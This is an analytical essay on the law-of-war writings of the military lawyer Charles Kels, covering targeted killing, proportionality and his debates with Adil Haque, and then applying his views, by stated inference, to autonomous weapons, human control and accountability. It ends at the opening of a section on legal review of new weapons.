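# Charles Kels on the law of war, and its bearing on autonomous weapons

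## Who Charles Kels is and what Kels has written

Charles G. Kels, who also writes as Charlie Kels, is an American lawyer and a judge advocate in the US Air Force Reserve. A judge advocate is a uniformed military lawyer whose duties include advising commanders on the law of war, the rules on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. These rules are also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Since at least 2012, Kels has written about them for legal blogs and journals, often in reply to other lawyers. Kels usually writes about fighting between states and armed groups such as al Qaeda or Hamas, where it is hardest to say which rules apply.

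### Career

Public information about Kels's career comes from the short author notes that accompany his articles. In December 2012 and July 2014 he was a major in the Reserve and an attorney for the Department of Homeland Security. Small Wars Journal, an online magazine on irregular warfare, describes him the same way. An undated note in Lawfare, a site on national security law, also calls him a major, but lists him as senior attorney for the American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body. His rank places that note before his promotion, which came between December 2016, when the international law blog Opinio Juris still introduced him as a major, and February 2019, when Defense One, a news site on military affairs, called him a lieutenant colonel. After his promotion he was a senior attorney at Homeland Security, according to his author page at Just Security, another national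 security law site, and an attorney-adviser in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser.

Each of these notes has a disclaimer that Kels writes in a personal capacity and that his views are not those of the Air Force or of his civilian employer at the time. His articles are therefore evidence of how one experienced practitioner understands the law of war, but not of the US government's position. He does draw on his job, though. In a 2014 exchange with a reader, he explained that judge advocates advise on operations and also train troops in the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). He wrote that a trainer needs a coherent account of the law, and that "just a set of rules" is not enough. He looks for such an account in much of his writing.

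### Writings

Kels's fullest treatment of the law of war is *The Perilous Position of the Laws of War*, which the Harvard National Security Journal published in its online edition on December 6, 2012. It discusses the dispute between the US government and human rights lawyers over counterterrorism, and argues that both sides misread the law of war, which soldiers learn as a code of conduct, not as a license to kill.

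Opinio Juris has published four of Kels's posts. The earliest, on a possible US intervention in Syria, discusses how international law and the US Constitution interact. *Henderson & Cavanagh on Self-Defense During Armed Conflict* (July 25, 2014) is a reply to two military lawyers, Ian Henderson and Bryan Cavanagh, on whether self-defense has any place in the law of war. *Contextualizing the Debate on First Strikes* (December 2, 2016) is about when fighting against an armed group legally becomes an armed conflict. The newest post concerns non-state actors and the powerful militaries that pursue them across borders.

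In November 2023, Kels published two pieces on the limits of a state's right to defend itself. *Self-Defense Proportionality* appeared as a guest post on Lawfire, a Duke University blog whose host welcomed Kels as a new contributor. *The Problem of Proportionality*, published by Just Security, disputes the law professor Adil Haque's claim that the civilian toll in Gaza made Israel's campaign as a whole unlawful. Haque answered within hours in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, writing that Kels's response "lacks legal substance". Citations in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, a later article on Israel's use of force in Gaza, date the exchange to November 14.

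The remaining two are about American constitutional questions rather than the law of war. *Congress May Make It Impossible to End a War* (2019), written for Defense One, is a polemic against a Senate vote. President Trump was planning to pull troops out of Syria and Afghanistan, and that February the Senate voted 70 to 26 to warn against a "precipitous withdrawal". To win support from both parties, the sponsors accepted wording from Senator Robert Menendez saying the bill was neither a declaration of war nor an authorization to use force. Kels focuses on that wording, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress the job of starting wars and the president the job of directing them, yet Congress was protesting the end of a campaign it had declined to approve.

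Kels's main example is Syria. In 2013 President Obama prepared to strike the Assad government over its use of chemical weapons, then handed the question to Congress, which never voted. By 2014 American aircraft were bombing the Islamic State in Syria anyway, and a ground force that the White House first put at fewer than 50 grew to 2,000. The British Parliament, which has no constitutional duty to vote on military action, voted against attacking Assad in 2013 and for joining the campaign against the Islamic State in 2015. Kels traces the American habit of going to war without a vote to President Truman, who took the country into Korea in 1950 without asking Congress. He leaves open whether Trump's withdrawals were wise, but objects that presidents can now enter a war without Congress and may soon need its approval to leave one.

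The article's closing line, that defeat may be the only exit left if Congress forbids a president to declare victory, is overstated. Kels himself calls the Senate measure nonbinding, so it could not forbid a president to do anything. The line fits only the "related efforts to restrict troop withdrawals" that he mentions in passing. His charge that Congress avoids votes on war does not depend on it.

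Kels wrote *Posse comitatus*, a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, during protests over racial injustice, while Trump was pressing for soldiers to restore order. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from direct police work inside the United States unless the Constitution or another statute allows it. The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which President Eisenhower used in 1957 to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock. Kels points out that Democratic lawmakers attached the 1878 act to an army funding bill after federal troops had left the defeated South, to make sure that the soldiers who had protected Black voters would not come back, though many Americans now see the act as a founding safeguard of civil liberty. No prosecutor has ever brought a case under it. Kels still wants soldiers kept out of policing, because he thinks keeping order is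 the job of state and local police and an army that takes sides at home loses the public's trust.

None of these nine pieces is about military AI. Kels comes closest in 2012, when he defends drone strikes, and in 2014, when he mentions his earlier work on "remotely-waged warfare".

### The law that the writings assume

The Defense One article is about who in Washington may take the country to war. International law has separate rules on when a state may resort to force, called *jus ad bellum*, which bind the state whoever signs the order. *Jus in bello* governs how the parties may use force once fighting has begun, whichever side is in the right. If one country invades another to seize a province, the invasion violates *jus ad bellum*, but the invader's pilots still comply with *jus in bello* if they bomb only airfields and barracks and take care in doing so. A defender who shoots prisoners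 violates *jus in bello*, however just the defense. Kels (2012) treats this separation as the foundation of the whole subject because it lets the same rules and protections cover every soldier, whether liberator or conqueror.

*Jus in bello* applies only in an armed conflict, of which there are two kinds. An international armed conflict is one between states. Almost any clash between their forces is enough, because the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions wanted to stop governments from escaping the rules by their choice of words. In 1937 Japan had called its invasion of China an "incident" and Chinese soldiers "bandits" to keep the treaties on warfare from applying, so the drafters wrote "armed conflict" where older texts had "war". Some scholars would still exempt border skirmishes by requiring a minimum level of violence. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, as does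 Kels, who rejected such a threshold in 2012, in 2016 and, in an aside, in 2023.

A non-international armed conflict sets a state against an organized armed group, or two such groups against each other. To reach that threshold, the fighting must be intense enough and the parties organized enough, two tests that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia settled on in its *Tadić* case in the 1990s. A weekend of riots fails both tests, but a rebel force with a chain of command that fights the army for months passes. Governments had long resisted any such category because applying the law of war to rebels seemed to dignify them.

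The conflict with al Qaeda fitted neither the international nor the non-international category of armed conflict well. After a CIA drone killed the explosives expert Haitham al-Yemeni in Pakistan in 2005, a UN investigator asked which body of law the United States thought it was following. The Bush administration replied that the country was in an international armed conflict with al Qaeda. Kels wrote in 2012 that this could not be right, because there was no state on the other side. Many lawyers read the Supreme Court's 2006 *Hamdan* decision as placing the conflict in the non-international category. Kels thought that category was an awkward fit too, because the Geneva Conventions' article on such conflicts was meant for civil wars, and a worldwide "non-international" war is close to a contradiction in terms.

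The label matters because it changes when the state may kill. In peacetime, human rights law allows the police to kill only when nothing else will protect life. Police who find a wanted bomb-maker asleep must arrest him, but in an armed conflict soldiers may shoot an enemy fighter asleep in his barracks. Kels borrows the phrases "kill or capture" for war and "capture or kill" for peace to summarize the difference. The wartime rules are stricter on some points. Police may use tear gas on a riot, for example, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. How far human rights law still binds soldiers during an armed conflict is disputed. Haque would let it require capture in many cases, and Kels objected in 2016 that this would leave little of the law of war in force outside pitched battles.

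Within an armed conflict, the first rule of targeting is distinction, which means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Combatants may be targeted because of their status, whatever they are doing at the time, so even a sleeping fighter has no protection. They gain protection once they are out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. Kels illustrates this limit by comparing two people descending by parachute. Troops on the ground may fire at a paratrooper who is coming down to fight, but not at someone who has jumped to escape.

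Distinction concerns how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The same rifle can be fired lawfully at a sentry or unlawfully at a farmer. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) relies on this point to defend autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention) against critics who argue that some of them are too unpredictable for any use to be lawful.

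A lawful attack may still kill civilians, but the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage he expects. Two expected civilian deaths may well be lawful in a strike on a large ammunition depot but would probably be excessive in a strike on one parked truck. No formula converts lives into military advantage, so, as *The Problem of Proportionality* says, "even extensive civilian harm is not automatically excessive". Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, so a strike that goes unexpectedly wrong is not unlawful for that reason alone. The commander must also take precautions, which means taking constant care to avoid preventable mistakes and limit harm to civilians.

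Proportionality also has two other legal meanings. In policing, force is proportionate if it matches the immediate threat from a suspect. In *jus ad bellum*, a state acting in self-defense must keep its whole response in proportion to the attack or danger that justified it. Kels ties that limit to the state's defensive aim, whereas Haque would also count the total harm to civilians, and most of their 2023 argument is about this difference.

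Most of what soldiers do in battle would be a crime at home. Belligerent immunity protects a lawful combatant from prosecution for acts of war that obey the law of war. An infantryman who kills an enemy in a firefight has not committed murder, and if the other side captures him, it may hold him as a prisoner but may not try him for that death. The immunity does not cover killing a prisoner. Jens David Ohlin, a law professor, observed in *Henderson & Cavanagh on Self-Defense & The Privilege of Combatancy* (2014) that a soldier with this protection has no need to plead self-defense. Lawyers disagree about how broad this protection is. Kels sees the law as licensing the soldier's conduct as well as limiting it. A contributor to Just Security argues that combatants have "a limited immunity" from punishment by the enemy state and no broader privilege to use violence.

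The usual view is that rebels in a civil war have no such immunity, and their own government may try them for taking up arms. Kels suspects that this is changing as the rules for the two kinds of conflict converge. His 2012 article gives an older example of overlap between them. Lincoln always regarded the Confederacy as an outlaw band within a single nation, yet the Union gave Confederate troops immunity for acts of war because it feared retaliation.

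## Kels's argument that the law of war is a code of conduct, not a license to kill

The debate over US strikes on al Qaeda is mostly about which rules apply. In *The Perilous Position of the Laws of War*, Kels argues that both sides have misunderstood what the rules are for.

US officials hold that the country is in an armed conflict with al Qaeda, and that its forces may therefore kill al Qaeda's members without warning, and detain them without trial, wherever the local government is "unable or unwilling" to act. Critics in universities and human rights organizations reply that armed conflict exists only on "hot battlefields" and that police rules apply everywhere else. Both sides treat the law of war as permission to kill, and they argue over when it applies. Kels thinks this undermines the law's legitimacy, because each side broadens or narrows the law's scope to get the counterterrorism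 policy it wants.

Soldiers learn the law of war as "a code of honor in combat". It separates the killing that is part of their job from the killing that would make them criminals, and Kels says they care more about that distinction than about which treaty article covers an operation. His main evidence is the Defense Department's policy of following the law of war in every military operation, however lawyers classify the operation. The department recognized that many operations in its former category of "military operations other than war" were not armed conflicts, but it applied the law of war to them anyway, sometimes adding much stricter rules of engagement.

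The last step in Kels's argument relies on the separation between *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*. He infers from it that people who object to targeted killing as such, however carefully soldiers do it, are really objecting to the decision to use force, and should take that objection to the political leaders who made the decision. Holding soldiers to police rules would undercut their immunity from prosecution, and Kels warns that if the law of war loses its authority, "lawlessness" may replace it rather than human rights law.

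Kels accepts that the law of war permits killing. He agrees with the Obama administration that targeting a particular enemy leader can be lawful, and he ends by calling the law "much more than" a license. He objects to people who treat it only as a license.

### The article's cases

Kels starts with the American Civil War, when Lincoln's administration had to decide whether secession was "a public war or a mere domestic insurrection". The answer would make Confederate soldiers either belligerents or criminals. The administration treated them as belligerents without recognizing them as such, which caused trouble with foreign governments and in court. After September 11, 2001, by contrast, the United States openly declared war on a non-state group. Kels does not spell this out, but the Civil War also supports his argument because Confederate soldiers got the benefit of the rules while the legal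 status of the conflict was still in dispute.

The Bush administration's account of the strike on al-Yemeni needed an enemy state, and there was none, so the only category left was non-international conflict. The Obama administration used that category when the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al Qaeda propagandist, sued the government, telling the court that *Hamdan* had recognized a non-international conflict with al Qaeda. Kels reads *Hamdan* differently, as holding that a government that claims the rights of a belligerent must also accept the duties. Military lawyers had opposed the Bush detention policies on that ground. Human rights lawyers opposed them too, but Kels says their real objection was to applying the law of war at all.

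The *Tadić* test of intensity and organization makes the official position harder to defend. The UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions doubted that al Qaeda and its affiliates, a "loosely linked" network, were organized enough to be a party to a conflict. The Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, said that scattered terrorist attacks and the response to them were not armed conflict, even if military units sometimes took part. Kels reports both opinions without rebutting them. He mentions a proposed third category, "transnational armed conflict", that would bring such fighting under the law of war, but concedes that international law does not recognize it.

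Kels uses the example of a sniper to show how police rules would limit the military. A sniper who may fire only as a last resort could fairly reply that he may not use force at all, and Kels thinks the same rule would make drones useless. He adds that police work requires control of the ground, so capturing al Qaeda members in a fortified compound could mean fighting a way in and out, with more deaths on all sides. That risk is real, but the sniper example assumes an armed conflict, which the critics dispute. Police snipers do fire only as a last resort, and a military sniper is exempt from that rule only if he is in an armed conflict.

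### Drones and remote warfare

Kels had defended drones more bluntly that July, in an op-ed for The Washington Times (2012) that called human rights lawyers "modern-day Luddites". He argued that a state may strike terrorists inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, and that this idea is much older than drones. In 1837 British forces entered US territory and burned the *Caroline*, a ship that American sympathizers had used to help Canadian rebels. Kels thought that ignoring terrorists in such havens would be derelict and a full invasion disproportionate, so drones were the remaining option.

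The op-ed is hard to reconcile with the article that followed four months later, in December. The op-ed presents the law of war mainly as a "more permissive" set of rules that makes drone strikes possible, which is the view Kels criticizes in the article. It also appeals to "all evidence" that drones are precise and save lives, but gives no figures.

Kels was more measured in an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, written after a drone strike killed al-Awlaki in 2011. He argued that a weapon is immoral in itself only if its makers designed it to cause gratuitous pain or to hit innocent people. Any other weapon should be judged by whether using it in a particular case is at least as discriminating as the alternative. Armies have always tried to strike from out of reach, and Kels noted that medieval knights executed captured crossbowmen as cowards. He worried that drones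 encourage both politicians and critics to believe that war can be riskless, and he expected that an enemy would one day have a fleet of them too.

Kels (2013), in *At the Intersection of Legal Regimes*, applied this to Syria. Two years earlier, government lawyers had argued that President Obama could bomb Libya without Congress, partly because American troops faced so little risk that the operation was not a "war" in the constitutional sense. Kels objected that the enemy also has a say in how far a war goes. He added that if standoff weapons do lower the barriers to war, the people who condemn them for inviting needless wars are right. In his view, advanced weapons "do not alter the legal requirements" for fighting. The post follows his 2012 recommendation to take objections about the use of force to the politicians who decide on it.

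### Bright-line rules and "naked" self-defense

Kels says that armed forces want "clear, bright line rules" because of who has to follow them. The typical case for a military lawyer is an eighteen-year-old private, far from home and under extreme pressure. A seasoned interrogator might bend a rule and know where to stop, but the private might not. Judge advocates therefore prefer to stay well inside the legal limit. The private can much more easily apply a rule that lets him shoot enemy fighters until they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight than one that requires him to judge first whether he could safely capture them. This argument works for status-based targeting and the protection of prisoners, but not for proportionality, which is just as much a part of the law of war and has no bright line.

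Kels later used the same argument against the Obama administration's Presidential Policy Guidance, a set of extra limits on counterterrorism strikes. Naz Modirzadeh, an international lawyer, had described the administration's blend of legal standards as "folk international law". In Lawfare's *Folk International Law and the Application of LOAC in Counterterrorism Operations*, Kels agreed that the blend was a mistake. Some European armies are used to moving between wartime and police rules, he wrote, but American forces would need "a major cultural shift" to do it. He thought the administration could have imposed more restraint through the rules of engagement, without presenting the limits as a new reading of international law.

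Other lawyers hoped to avoid the question of armed conflict. Under a theory that the law professor Kenneth Anderson called "naked" self-defense, a state acting in self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter need not follow the law of war or human rights law. Under this theory, its strikes need only meet the *jus ad bellum* requirements of necessity and proportionality. The theory drew support from Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who had spoken of states being in an armed conflict "or in legitimate self-defense".

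Kels rejects the theory because it makes the rules of conduct depend on the reason for fighting. If two pilots bomb identical barracks, one for a country under attack and the other for its attacker, the law of war applies the same limits and immunity to both. If self-defense were the only source of legal authority, the second pilot would have none. Since each government usually claims to be the defender, each could then treat the other's pilots as murderers. Kels wrote in *Henderson & Cavanagh on Self-Defense During Armed Conflict* (2014) that the theory also confuses targeting. Self-defense requires an imminent attack, but in war a soldier may shoot an enemy who poses no immediate threat. Kels found it confusing that the Obama administration talked about imminent threats in what it considered an armed conflict.

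The 2014 post does give self-defense a place in the morality behind the law. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers are legitimate targets because they can injure others, and Paul Kahn, a legal philosopher, bases a soldier's right to kill on the risk that each side imposes on the other. Taken strictly, Kahn's view would call into question a drone pilot's right to kill, since the pilot faces no physical danger from the people below. Kels allows that mutual risk may have nothing to do with the law, which does not require equal danger or losses, but he keeps the idea as a way to explain the rules to troops. Henderson, one of the two lawyers Kels was answering, replied that he would rather set the legal limits and leave moral decisions to the commander.

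### The critics' case

The critics' best argument is that the law of war allows killings that human rights law forbids, so a planned killing can be lawful only if there is an armed conflict. Kels quotes the UN special rapporteur, who wrote that a premeditated killing by law enforcement officials cannot be legal, because outside armed conflict killing may never be an operation's only objective. He also quotes Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, who argued that targeted killings "violate the right to life" where there is no armed conflict. If they are right and there was no armed conflict in Pakistan in 2005, the strike on al-Yemeni was unlawful even if the operator identified him correctly and harmed nobody else.

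The Defense Department's policy does not resolve this. Following the law of war in peacetime is harmless where its rules protect people, as when soldiers on a relief mission treat a detainee as well as they would a prisoner of war, but not where the rules allow soldiers to kill people whom the police would have to arrest. The policy is also a poor guide to al-Yemeni's case because it covers the armed forces, and the CIA carried out that strike.

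The objection is also not always about the resort to force. If Pakistan had agreed to the strike, the United States would not have violated Pakistan's rights under *jus ad bellum*, but the rapporteur's objection would be just as strong. Kels's claim that his opponents are really making "an *ad bellum* argument" fits those who oppose the whole campaign, but not those who say that a particular person had a right not to be killed.

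Brooks, in *Drones and the International Rule of Law*, gives another reason to take the threshold seriously. International law has no independent court system to settle and enforce the meaning of legal terms, so it works only if states share an understanding of those terms and mostly stick to it. "Armed conflict" is one of the terms that matter most, because a state that can define it as it likes can also decide when the wartime rules on killing apply. The problem extends beyond al Qaeda. Just Security's *2026 JAB Syllabus Supplement* (2025), a teaching guide, includes US lethal strikes on suspected drug traffickers among its topics on the use of force. Even if the forces followed every rule of targeting, someone would still have to show that an armed conflict with the traffickers existed.

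Kels accepts part of this in 2012. He writes that a world under the law of war "would be a warzone", and that US promises not to apply it everywhere give other countries little comfort. But he mentions only in a parenthesis that lawyers disagree about how far human rights law still applies during armed conflict, and says he will not discuss it. The omission matters because if human rights law does still apply, a soldier could follow the whole code and still kill someone unlawfully.

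### The exchange with Haque

Kels took up that question four years later in an exchange with Haque. Haque had proposed that a state's first strike on an armed group should be enough to start an armed conflict, so that the law of war would cover the strike. Other lawyers warned that this would also bring in the wartime rules on killing. Haque answered that the law of war only restricts force and never authorizes it, so applying it sooner could do no harm. Kels disagreed, describing the law as a system of "licenses and limitations". He asked whether a 75-mile-per-hour speed limit does not, in some way, permit driving at 70.

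In his reply in Just Security's *The Laws of War*, Haque calls this view "both false and dangerous". He points out that a 75-mile-per-hour speed limit does not permit anyone to drive drunk or without a license. A pilot who bombs a lawful target without orders will still face a court-martial, so obeying the law of war is not enough to make an attack lawful. A first strike can also obey every rule of *jus in bello* and still be aggression, which international law forbids and therefore cannot authorize. Haque argues that belligerent immunity does not release soldiers from their own country's law or from human rights treaties. He adds that armies already order soldiers to capture fighters when it is safe to do so, which makes it hard to argue that soldiers could not follow such a rule.

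In his first letter, *Response to The Laws of War* (Just Security), Kels replied that rules of engagement bind soldiers because they are orders, not because they are a second body of law. He compared war to ice hockey, which has its own code for conduct that would be assault anywhere else. He argued that players who no longer trusted the code would hurt each other more, and that in war civilians would suffer most. Haque answered in *A Right to Fight?* (Just Security) that hockey players are not outside the ordinary law, because criminal law itself allows people to consent to the risks of a sport. His argument about rules of engagement required only that they be binding, since a state that can bind its soldiers more tightly through orders can also do so by ratifying a treaty.

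Haque has the stronger logical argument, since one set of rules can fail to prohibit an act that another forbids. But Kels has stronger evidence about how states understand the law. In his second letter, *Response to A Right to Fight?*, published by Just Security, he cites the Lieber Code (the Union army's rules from the Civil War), the Hague Conventions and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to support the view that combatants "may be targeted at any time and any place". However, he limits this claim to "at least" international armed conflicts, and he had argued in 2012 that the conflict with al Qaeda was not one. His best evidence therefore concerns a different kind of war from the one that started the dispute.

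### How the position changed

The exchange moved Kels closer to the critics' view on the threshold for applying the law of war. In 2012 he had written that this law "does not enable hostilities" and that soldiers worry little about when it applies. These claims are consistent, because a code that only restrains people can safely apply everywhere. By the second letter he was stressing that the law both protects and authorizes, and that this is a reason to mark clearly "where and when" it applies. He also accepted that states widely recognize the *Tadić* test. In the 2016 post he had already found "at least some" validity in the fear that a war without borders could make the whole world a war zone.

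The Obama administration reported that its strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" killed only one non-combatant in 2016. Gabor Rona, a human rights lawyer, doubted the figure, partly because he thought the government was applying the law of war where there was no armed conflict. Ryan Goodman, a law professor, replied that Rona had confused a policy label with a legal category. In *Civilian Casualties and the Law-Policy Conundrum*, Kels (2017) sided with Rona, because the number of "non-combatants" killed depends on how the government defines the word. He also wrote that innocent people are likely to die whenever armies use force, however advanced the technology. This was a more cautious view of drones than he had taken in *The Washington Times*.

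In the 2017 post Kels also calls it "axiomatic" that the law of war does not apply outside armed conflict, and says no policy can change this. In 2012 he had quoted Rona's remark that war "takes two to tango" as an example of the human rights position he was criticizing, but in 2017 he accepts the legal point behind it. The Defense Department can still train its troops to follow the law of war everywhere, but on this view the training cannot make a killing lawful if there is no armed conflict.

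Kels still insists on keeping *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello* apart. His 2023 Just Security article on Gaza is based on that separation, and he took up the same subject in the Lawfire post subtitled "In Defense of Self-Defense". In the Just Security article, he argues that expected harm to civilians is a matter for *jus in bello*, which weighs it attack by attack, while proportionality in self-defense exists to stop governments from using self-defense as a cover for conquest. Kels says there is no settled way to weigh a war's aims against its total civilian toll, "because that is not the law". He adds that no state under severe attack would obey a rule requiring it to do so.

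In 2012, Kels told critics of targeted killing to direct their objections to the decision to use force. Haque made that kind of objection to the war in Gaza, and Kels replied that *jus ad bellum* did not support it and that whether the military response was wise or ethical was not a legal question. The two positions are consistent, because Kels had always meant a political argument, but critics have less law to appeal to than the 2012 article might suggest.

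Haque offers more evidence than Kels about the law itself. In his reply for Just Security, he cites UN Security Council debates about Israel's campaigns in Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza in 2009, 2012 and 2014. Several dozen states called the force disproportionate because of the total harm to civilians, and Haque says none of Israel's defenders claimed that the total was irrelevant. Kels relies mainly on the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which represents one department of one government. He also quotes the law professor Marty Lederman, who says that few if any states have confirmed the rule Haque describes. The debates do not settle the question, because a state can condemn a war as disproportionate without meaning to endorse a precise legal test. Just Security's *Assessing Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, written after the Palestinian death toll had passed 35,000, still describes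 "heated disagreement" about how far Israel's right of self-defense extends.

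## Autonomous weapons: human judgment, accountability and legal review

Kels and his critics disagreed about when the wartime rules on killing apply, but they all assumed that a person would apply them. Autonomous weapons put that assumption in doubt. Searches by name found nothing by Kels on these weapons or on military AI, but they may have missed an article because his author pages at Lawfare, Just Security and Small Wars Journal list no titles. Any application of his views to autonomous weapons is therefore an inference.

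Kels's writing on drones is his closest work to the subject of autonomous weapons, and it applies only in part. In *Much Ado About Drones*, an essay for the Penn alumni magazine, he predicted that drones "will not extinguish the human element of combat". He quoted Nathaniel Hawthorne, who saw the Navy's ironclads in 1862 and imagined machines fighting wars in which nobody got hurt, except by accident. Some of the worst slaughter of the Civil War came afterward. But the drones that Kels defended had pilots. In *Michael Lewis' Response to Gabor Rona on Targeted Killing*, Lewis (2012) agreed with Rona that drones are "stupid" because they make no targeting decisions, and added that the law would regulate them fundamentally differently if they ever did.

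Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several weapons that have been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions for decades, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Patriot air defense system and the Harpy, a munition that circles an area until it finds a target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons built on modern AI need separate rules because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and often use models first developed for civilian purposes.

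### Human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, on November 21, 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify a level because the appropriate level depends on the weapon. A ship's gun may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, which leaves no time for anyone to approve each shot, so people exercise their judgment when they decide to switch it on. A weapon that hunts for vehicles in a populated district would need much closer attention. The directive bans no type of weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive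 the review if the military need is urgent.

Two days before the directive came out, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a treaty banning "fully autonomous" weapons before any country built them. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, described the two documents as opposite approaches. In 2013 the British organization Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard, and Human Rights Watch and other campaigners adopted it. They generally use the term to mean that a person should understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, and be able to stop an attack in time.

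Control is a more demanding standard than judgment. A commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for six hours may have judged the risks well, but if he cannot call it back, he has no control over what it attacks in the fifth hour. But "meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate". In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the Air Force's school for judge advocates, Cook set out to define "meaningful human control".

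In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross made a more specific proposal. It recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and any designed to attack people, including infantry. It would allow others, such as weapons that shoot down missiles, but only against targets that are military by nature. Their use would also have to be limited in time and area, with no civilians present and a person able to intervene.

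Human Rights Watch's case for banning autonomous weapons depends partly on soldiers' human qualities. *Losing Humanity report*, a summary by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, says the weapons would lack such qualities, which provide "legal and non-legal checks" on killing civilians. One such check is that soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd. Law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied in Lawfare that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did not seem to feel any need for robots to destroy civilians and their property. That is true of Assad, but it does not answer the point about other armies, some of which have refused such orders.

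Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons have in mind an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons well, which real soldiers often do not. Some of these critics say that a decision to kill requires someone who can suffer for it and who risks sacrifice, and others say that machines without understanding or compassion will never be able to obey the law. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that the plane was descending toward the ship. The ship's Aegis system was recording that it was climbing. Machines make such mistakes too, and a human operator may not catch them. In 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

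Wittes (2012) makes a similar objection in his title, *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?* The question assumes that such robots will exist. If they do, an army that keeps using less accurate soldiers will kill civilians it could have spared, which is a serious drawback of a ban. Until then, the *Vincennes* case shows only that people are fallible, and the Tornado case shows that a crew with a minute to decide may add very little to the machine's assessment.

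Kels's published views give some support to each side. His typical soldier is a frightened eighteen-year-old who needs simple rules, and software can apply some simple rules more consistently than such a soldier can. Kels also accepts that the law does not require both sides to face equal danger, so he could not easily object to a weapon because its users face none. But his preference for bright-line rules would count against a standard as loose as "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which gives a lieutenant little idea of what to do. By the same reasoning, he would prefer the Red Cross limits on time, area and type of target, though he might well reject its ban on targeting people, because he defends the rule that soldiers may attack enemy fighters at any time.

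### Accountability

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by machines that learn, and in 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a group of civilians. If its programmers could not have predicted that particular attack, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless, there may be nobody whom a court can fairly convict.

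Criminal law makes the problem worse because most war crimes require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but this rule doesn't cover a machine's actions because a machine cannot commit a crime. Abou-Elias and Mauldin, in *(AI)mageddon*, add the practical difficulty that the error might be in the sensor, the code, the algorithm or the orders. Each organization involved can blame another. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that such obstacles would weaken the law's power to deter violations.

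Those who reject the idea of a gap say that the person who launches the weapon is the attacker and has the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever the weapon does after launch. If he sends it into a market knowing it cannot tell a fighter from a shopper, he is as guilty as if he had fired an unguided rocket. Directive 3000.09 also requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. States remain responsible for what their armed forces do, and in 2019 the governments taking part in UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call proposals to prohibit the weapons outright "misguided" and would regulate their use under existing law.

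This is convincing for a reckless launch, but less so when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon that fails in a way nobody expected. The law judges him by what he could reasonably foresee, so he has probably committed no crime. The state may owe compensation, but the victims' families usually cannot sue a foreign government over what its forces did in war.

The same thing happens without autonomous weapons. In August 2021 an American drone with a human crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Autonomy could make such cases much more common, because it increases the number of failures that no individual foresaw and makes it harder to find out what went wrong. The Kabul strike is a reason to doubt that a human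 operator guarantees accountability, but it hardly justifies accepting less accountability.

In his reply to Kels in Just Security, Haque separated whether an act is wrong from whether the person who did it deserves blame. He was writing about ordinary soldiers in unjust wars, but the distinction also helps with autonomous weapons. If one attacks civilians, that can be a wrong the state has to explain and repair, even if no officer deserves prison.

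Kels's reading of *Hamdan*, that belligerent rights bring belligerent duties, suggests a stricter answer. Belligerent immunity belongs to combatants, who are people. When an autonomous weapon lawfully kills an enemy soldier, the people who used it need protection from a murder charge. It would be odd if they could claim the weapon's lawful killings as their own acts of war but disown its unlawful ones. This inference identifies who should answer for the weapon but leaves open how careless that person must have been before a court may convict him. Most of the disagreement about the responsibility gap is over the required degree of carelessness.

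### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result, and no international body checks it.

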